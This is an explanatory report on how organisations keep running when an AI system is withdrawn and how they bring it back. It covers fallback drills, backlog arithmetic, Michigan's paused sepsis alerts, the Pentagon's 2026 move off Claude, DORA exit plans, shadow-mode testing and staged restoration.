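A more demanding proposal is that an organisation should be able to run for 72 hours without AI, under stress and with the staff it has that week. The organisation would measure its error rate without AI, the share of staff who have taken part in a drill, and the *time to safe manual control*, meaning how long people take to stabilise the process by hand. The suggested target for a chemical plant is 30 minutes.

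Nobody has shown that organisations that meet these measures cope better in a real failure. The 72-hour length is a round number, and the waiting times in the inventory of decisions are a better basis for choosing it.

A long test can still reveal problems that a two-hour drill would miss. A 72-hour test with eight-hour shifts includes nine shifts and eight handovers, and a small delay on the first day can become a large backlog by the third. The bank could instead run the nine shifts one at a time over several months. This would be cheaper and less risky, but it would not show how tired people become or whether the backlog keeps growing.

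Managers learn more from the share of staff who have done a drill if they also consider the size of a shift. Suppose a centre has 20 analysts and picks three at random for each night shift. If six of the 20 have done a drill, there is a 32% chance that nobody on a given night has done one. If 12 have, the chance is 5%. The centre could also make sure that every night shift includes at least one analyst who has done a drill.

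### What clean drills can prove

Even a perfect record of drills leaves a lot of doubt. If the fallback fails with probability p, the chance of n successful drills in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record is the one that would produce such a record only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

Tan gives this as a standard result, at the 95% confidence level, for independent trials of a fixed rule. The table applies it to a bank that holds one drill a month.

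| Drills without a failure | Time needed | Failure rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 months | 26% |
| 30 | 2½ years | 10% |
| 60 | 5 years | 5% |
| 300 | 25 years | 1% |

The approximation gives 30% for ten drills, so the table uses the exact figure there. One failure in 30 drills would raise the limit from 10% to about 15%.

The real uncertainty is greater. Thirty drills with the same day shift are not 30 independent trials, and they provide little evidence about how the night shift would perform. Staff leave and software changes over two and a half years, so the earliest drills may have tested a fallback that no longer exists. If the bank rewrites the rule, it has to start counting drills again.

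Drills are much better at finding faults than at proving there are none. A fault that spoils one drill in five has an 89% chance of appearing at least once in ten drills. Routine use provides far more evidence about individual decisions, because the bank applies its rule to 500 payments every day. The bank can soon estimate how often analysts misread the card, but it still needs drills to learn whether a whole centre can switch over in time.

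### Keeping the rule up to date

A rule can go out of date when the conditions it was written for change. In the earlier example, the bank had 200 payments an hour to check and enough analysts to handle 300. If the number of payments grows by 8% a year, analysts will face 317 an hour after six years. Even if they follow the card perfectly, they will fall further behind every hour.

Regular reviews can catch gradual changes like this:

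| How often | What to check | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Every month | Ring every number on the card, and replace old printed copies | Duty manager |
| Every three months | Apply the rule to recent payments, then count its errors and the checks needed in the busiest hour | An analyst |
| Every year | Recalculate the limits, run a drill for a full shift and sign the card again | The centre's manager and an analyst |

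Other changes cannot wait for the next review. The bank should retest the card, and rewrite it if necessary, when:

- the AI starts making another kind of decision, or the supplier replaces the model
- someone changes a screen, data feed or phone system that the card mentions
- the centre loses staff or takes on work from another site
- investigators find a kind of fraud that the rule misses
- the law or a contract changes what the bank may do with a payment
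- staff use the fallback in a real failure, or fail a drill.

Knight's change to Power Peg in 2005 shows why software belongs on this list. The people who moved the counter were working on another application, and Knight had no written procedure requiring them to retest the old function. The bank can prevent this by adding the question "Does any fallback card use this?" to its form for approving software changes.

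Reviewers also have to consider what could go wrong. American brokers had to review their trading controls at least once a year, and Knight carried out reviews. According to the SEC, Knight's initial assessment mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. Knight did not consider, then or in later reviews, what would happen if the order program itself malfunctioned. Staff disagreed about whether some of the procedures required them to evaluate a control or only to confirm that it existed. At the bank, reviewers would do better to start with a specific failure, such as the AI releasing every payment it receives, and follow the card from there.

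Each card should show its next review date. If the review is late, staff should keep using the card, since an old rule is usually better than none. The bank can restrict the AI instead, for example by having an analyst approve every payment over £10,000 until the review is complete. The extra work would give managers a reason to finish reviews on time.

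## Running without the AI for months, and bringing it back

A court case or a search for a new supplier can keep an AI out of use for months. A fallback rule that staff can tolerate for an afternoon may fail over that time because work piles up, people get tired, and staff have to handle cases that the AI used to take care of and nobody counted.

### How a backlog grows

A hypothetical benefits office is open seven days a week and receives 500 claims a day. Without its AI, staff can decide only 350 a day, so the backlog grows by 150 a day and reaches 1,050 after a week. A new claim then waits three days (1,050 ÷ 350), which many claimants would hardly notice. After 90 days, the backlog is 13,500 and the wait is more than five weeks.

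The office could adopt a rule for clear cases, such as "Approve a renewal if income, rent and household are the same as last year". Ordinary software can apply this rule and settle 200 of the 500 new claims that arrive each day. Staff can decide 350 claims a day, so they can handle the other 300 and reduce the backlog by 50. A backlog of 1,050 would clear in 21 days. If the office waits 90 days before adopting the rule, the larger backlog takes 270 days to clear.

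Fatigue can easily use up this margin. If tired staff decide 310 claims a day instead of 350, the one-week backlog takes 105 days to clear. If they decide fewer than 300, the backlog grows again.

The calculation also assumes that the remaining claims take no longer than average, but they probably do, because the rule has removed the easiest ones. If a clear-cut renewal takes six minutes and any other claim takes 18, the average for the original mix is 13.2 minutes. In the 4,620 minutes it takes to decide 350 claims from that mix, staff could decide only 257 of the harder ones. With 300 of those arriving each day, the backlog would grow by 43 a day despite the rule.

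To keep up, the office needs another 780 minutes of casework a day, or two more caseworkers who each spend six and a half hours on claims. A third could work on the backlog. If the rule has already settled the backlog's 420 clear-cut claims, the other 630 would take the third caseworker about a month.

The true workload may be higher still. The AI may have merged duplicate claims or asked people for missing payslips, and a count of decisions would not include that work.

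### What the rule does to the people it sorts

The renewal rule can only approve a claim, and a caseworker looks at everything else. A rule that refused claims could shorten the queue just as quickly, but it would hurt people before anyone had considered their circumstances. Appeals would also take up some of the time it saved. If it refused 100 claims a day, 15 people appealed, and each appeal took as long as four ordinary decisions, appeals would use 60% of that time.

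Even a rule that only approves claims leaves some people worse off than others. Self-employed people's incomes change every year, so they would always join the slow queue, while people on fixed salaries would get an answer at once. This hardly matters for an afternoon, but over several months some self-employed people could fall behind with their rent. The office should compare waiting times and refusals across groups every month, and set aside staff time for the oldest claims.

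Because staff can read and follow the rule, the office can tell people exactly why they are waiting or why it turned them down. Whoever hears an appeal must have the authority to set the rule aside. If they can only apply it again, they will catch typing errors but not cases the rule doesn't suit.

Replacing an AI with ordinary software doesn't remove people's legal rights. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects, whether or not the software uses AI. If a contract or the person's consent permits such a decision, the person can still ask for human intervention and contest the result.

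### Michigan's sepsis alerts

In April 2020, the University of Michigan paused an AI called the Epic Sepsis Model because nurses said they were getting too many alerts. The model estimates a patient's chance of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within the next six hours. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) examined the model's alerts there and at three other health systems when COVID-19 arrived.

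| | Three weeks before the first COVID-19 case | Three weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Patients in the 24 hospitals | 10,159 | 6,634 |
| Alerts a day | 953 | 1,363 |
| Share of patients with an alert | 9% | 21% |

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and many of the extra alerts may have been correct. The model may also have become less accurate because the patients no longer resembled those in its training data. Wong and colleagues did not measure its accuracy, so we cannot use their figures to distinguish between the two explanations.

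Neither their article nor the university's account, Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike*, describes what replaced the alerts or how the hospital decided to restore them. Piatek quotes Karandeep Singh, who heads the university's committee on clinical AI, describing the alert threshold in the present tense, which suggests the alerts had returned by then.

The obvious replacement for the AI might also have overloaded nurses when the number of sick patients surged. Before AI, hospitals often used a simple rule that flags patients with at least two signs from a short list, including a temperature above 38°C, a pulse above 90 and more than 20 breaths a minute. It would have flagged many COVID-19 patients.

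### Removing Claude from the US government

The Pentagon took about seven months to replace Anthropic's Claude with other companies' AI models. The original six-month deadline was 27 August 2026. Breaking Defense (2026) reported that the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, allowed 180 days in a memo of 6 March, which set the deadline at 2 September. An almost identical memo of 2 April restarted the 180 days and moved the deadline to 29 September.

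The March memo also gave contractors 180 days to stop using Anthropic's products in their Pentagon work, and only Davies could grant exceptions, according to CBS News. Exemptions were for critical activities "where no viable alternative exists", and units applying for one had to submit a plan for reducing the risk, according to The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026). This could reward poor preparation, because a unit that had prepared an alternative could not ask to keep Claude. An organisation that copies this process could avoid that problem by giving each exempt unit a deadline for having a tested fallback.

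Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that swapping one model for another on a classified network takes minutes, but retraining the people who relied on the old one takes much longer. In mid-March, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would be more than a month before the military even began moving off the Anthropic tools it was using in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

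The Pentagon had completed about 90% of its move off Anthropic by 10 September, according to Emil Michael, the under secretary who oversees the department's technology (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). In early October, BBC News Mundo reported that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude (*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic*, 2026).

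Michael called it a mistake to have relied on a single model, and said that users of Maven, an intelligence system, liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better. That is the impression of an official on one side of the dispute, not a measurement. Vincent mentions no written rules for working without any model. Claude stayed in use while the Pentagon installed its replacements, so the case is little evidence of how the military would cope with a sudden loss.

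Some civilian agencies had to reinstate Anthropic after removing it. The GSA, which handles much of the government's purchasing, removed Anthropic from its AI platform and its main supplier list on 27 February. On 26 March, a federal court in California temporarily blocked the president's order, and the agency restored Anthropic to both.

In August, the California judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the government's broad measures against Anthropic were unlawful, although the Pentagon was free to choose its own supplier, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). MeriTalk reported that the government won on one claim involving several agencies, including NASA, because the record did not show that they had taken a final action.

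The Pentagon had also designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under a second law, which Anthropic challenged in a separate case. An appeals court in Washington upheld that designation on 25 September (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). The vote was 2–1, and on 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. On 20 November, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. The Pentagon does not have to go back to Claude even if Anthropic wins.

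### Notice periods and exit plans

An agency that deleted its Claude set-up on 27 February might have wanted it back four weeks later. An exit plan should therefore list what to keep, such as settings, test cases and records of past decisions, and where to store it without the supplier's help. It should also list other companies' products that contain the model, which the organisation may not know about.

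Suppliers retire models for ordinary commercial reasons too. In 2025, Anthropic promised in its developer documentation to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. That may be enough time to test another model but not to replace one with people. If the benefits office needs 30 days to recruit its two extra caseworkers and 45 to train them, they won't be ready until 15 days after a 60-day notice period ends. In that time, the backlog would grow by about 650, even with the renewal rule in place.

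A notice period in a contract gives little protection against a government order. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said this forced it to take both down immediately for all users, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). On 30 June, the company said Fable 5 was widely available again, but it restored Mythos 5 only to US organisations that the government had approved. The models had been out for only a few days, so few organisations can have come to depend on them, but a similar order against an established model could do much more damage.

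The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to have exit strategies for outside technology services that support critical or important functions. Firms must be able to leave a supplier without disrupting their business or harming service to customers. They must document their exit plans, test them sufficiently and review them periodically. They must also identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another supplier or in-house.

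Under DORA, contracts for these services must include an adequate transition period in which the supplier keeps providing the service. A bank losing its fraud model could use that time to recruit analysts and test the written rule on recent payments. But DORA does not require the alternative to work without AI, so a bank could plan to replace one supplier's model with another's and have no plan for losing both.

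### Finding the cause

Before restoring an AI, the organisation needs to know why it removed the AI and whether that reason still applies. The right response to Michigan's alerts depended on their cause. If the patients really were sicker, the hospital needed more nurses or a higher alert threshold. If the model had become less accurate, the hospital needed to correct it or wait for the usual mix of patients to return. A fall in alerts would not have shown which explanation was right.

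A supplier's update is not enough on its own to justify bringing a model back. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* tested the second version of Epic's model on 227,091 hospital stays in four health systems. The model's accuracy varied considerably between institutions, and it still produced many false alarms. The study recommended that each hospital test the model on its own patients.

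If a law or contract caused the withdrawal, there may be no fault to find. The model still needs testing before it goes back into use, because the work may have changed in the meantime and the supplier may have changed the model to satisfy the government.

### Comparing the AI with the fallback

The organisation can then run the AI in shadow mode, unless the order that removed it also forbids this. In the invented benefits office, experienced reviewers could decide 1,000 randomly chosen claims without seeing the answer from either the AI or the fallback (the renewal rule and the caseworkers together).

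| Result | Claims |
|---|---|
| Both right | 925 |
| Only the AI right | 35 |
| Only the fallback right | 25 |
| Both wrong | 15 |

The AI was wrong on 40 claims and the fallback on 50. Only the 60 claims on which exactly one of them was right can help show which is more accurate, and the AI was right on 35 of those. If the two were equally accurate, the AI would still be right on at least 35 of the 60 about 12% of the time. The office therefore needs a larger sample before it can conclude that the AI is more accurate.

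The comparison is fair only if the AI uses information available when staff had to decide. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the Epic Sepsis Model identified high-risk patients in 87% of cases. The figure fell to 53% when researchers used only data from before a doctor ordered a blood culture, a test for infection in the blood. The model had partly learned to pick up signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

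In shadow mode, where the AI runs but staff don't act on its answers, it can also appear to detect problems that caseworkers had already noticed. A caseworker might ask a claimant for extra bank statements because something looks wrong, and the AI might then flag the claim because of that request. To prevent this, the office should save the AI's answer before a caseworker opens the file.

An AI that does well in shadow mode may still achieve little if staff ignore its answers. At one major health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023. The office should therefore also look at what staff did with the AI's answers before the withdrawal.

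### Restoring it by stages

If the AI passes, the office can return work to it gradually:

| Stage | What the AI does | When to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Second opinion | Shows its answer after a caseworker has decided | Reviewers find that caseworkers still reject its mistakes |
| Small share | Decides 50 randomly chosen claims a day, which reviewers check before anyone receives a letter | Fewer than 30 of the first 500 are wrong |
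| Full return | Decides the kinds of claim it handled before | Random checks continue indefinitely |

The limit of 30 mistakes in 500 claims is based on the AI's 4% error rate in shadow mode. At that rate, it should make about 20 mistakes, and it would reach 30 by chance about 2% of the time. If its true error rate had doubled to 8%, this test would stop it about 96% of the time.

The office should keep the extra caseworkers until the last stage has gone well for some time. If it lets them go when the AI starts its trial, it will have nobody to take the claims back. A named manager should approve each stage, and the system should not switch back automatically.

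### Decisions made in the meantime

Every record should show whether the AI, the renewal rule or a caseworker made the decision. Otherwise, the AI could learn to copy a crude temporary rule when it is next trained. Before reconnecting the AI, staff must also close the claims decided without it, or it may process them again.

The office cannot reopen all 45,000 claims it receives over 90 days. If it decides them all and the fallback wrongly refuses 3%, then 1,350 people don't receive money they should have. If the fallback refuses 9,000 claims in total, 15% of the refusals are wrong, and reviewers who check 100 refusals a day could get through them all in 90 days.

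Reviewers could start with claims refused under the fallback rules that the restored AI would have approved, then check a random sample of the other refusals to estimate how many mistakes remain. If the office removed the AI because it refused too many people, reviewers should instead start with the claimants who would suffer most from a mistake, such as those facing eviction.

Wrongly approved claims need different treatment, because people may have spent the money in good faith. A caseworker should review each one before the office asks for repayment, and the claimant should be able to appeal. Claimants should not have to repay money just because the restored AI's decision differs from the fallback decision.

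### Keeping the fallback instead

Sometimes the AI should not come back, because a simple rule, such as the two-fact bail rule described earlier, does nearly as well. Oregon's child-abuse hotline adopted its replacement procedure as its new way of working, not as a temporary measure.

For the benefits office, the choice may depend on staff costs. If each extra caseworker costs £40,000 a year, the two the office needs would cost £80,000. If the AI's licence, monitoring and drills cost £150,000 and the AI is not clearly more accurate, the office should keep the rule and the caseworkers. If it needed four extra caseworkers, the AI would be slightly cheaper. The office would also have to consider how long people wait for an answer, since caseworkers are slower than software even when there are enough of them.

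A hospital that gives up on one AI system could reasonably test another. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* contrasts the Epic model with TREWS, a sepsis system that Johns Hopkins developed with nurses and intensive-care doctors. In a trial at several hospitals, TREWS reduced deaths from sepsis. The two systems differ in too many ways to show which difference mattered.

If the office keeps the rule for good, it should publish it, make the extra caseworkers' jobs permanent and continue to compare results across groups. The software that applies the rule can also fail, so caseworkers need a printed copy of the rule and a way to look up last year's claims without the software.
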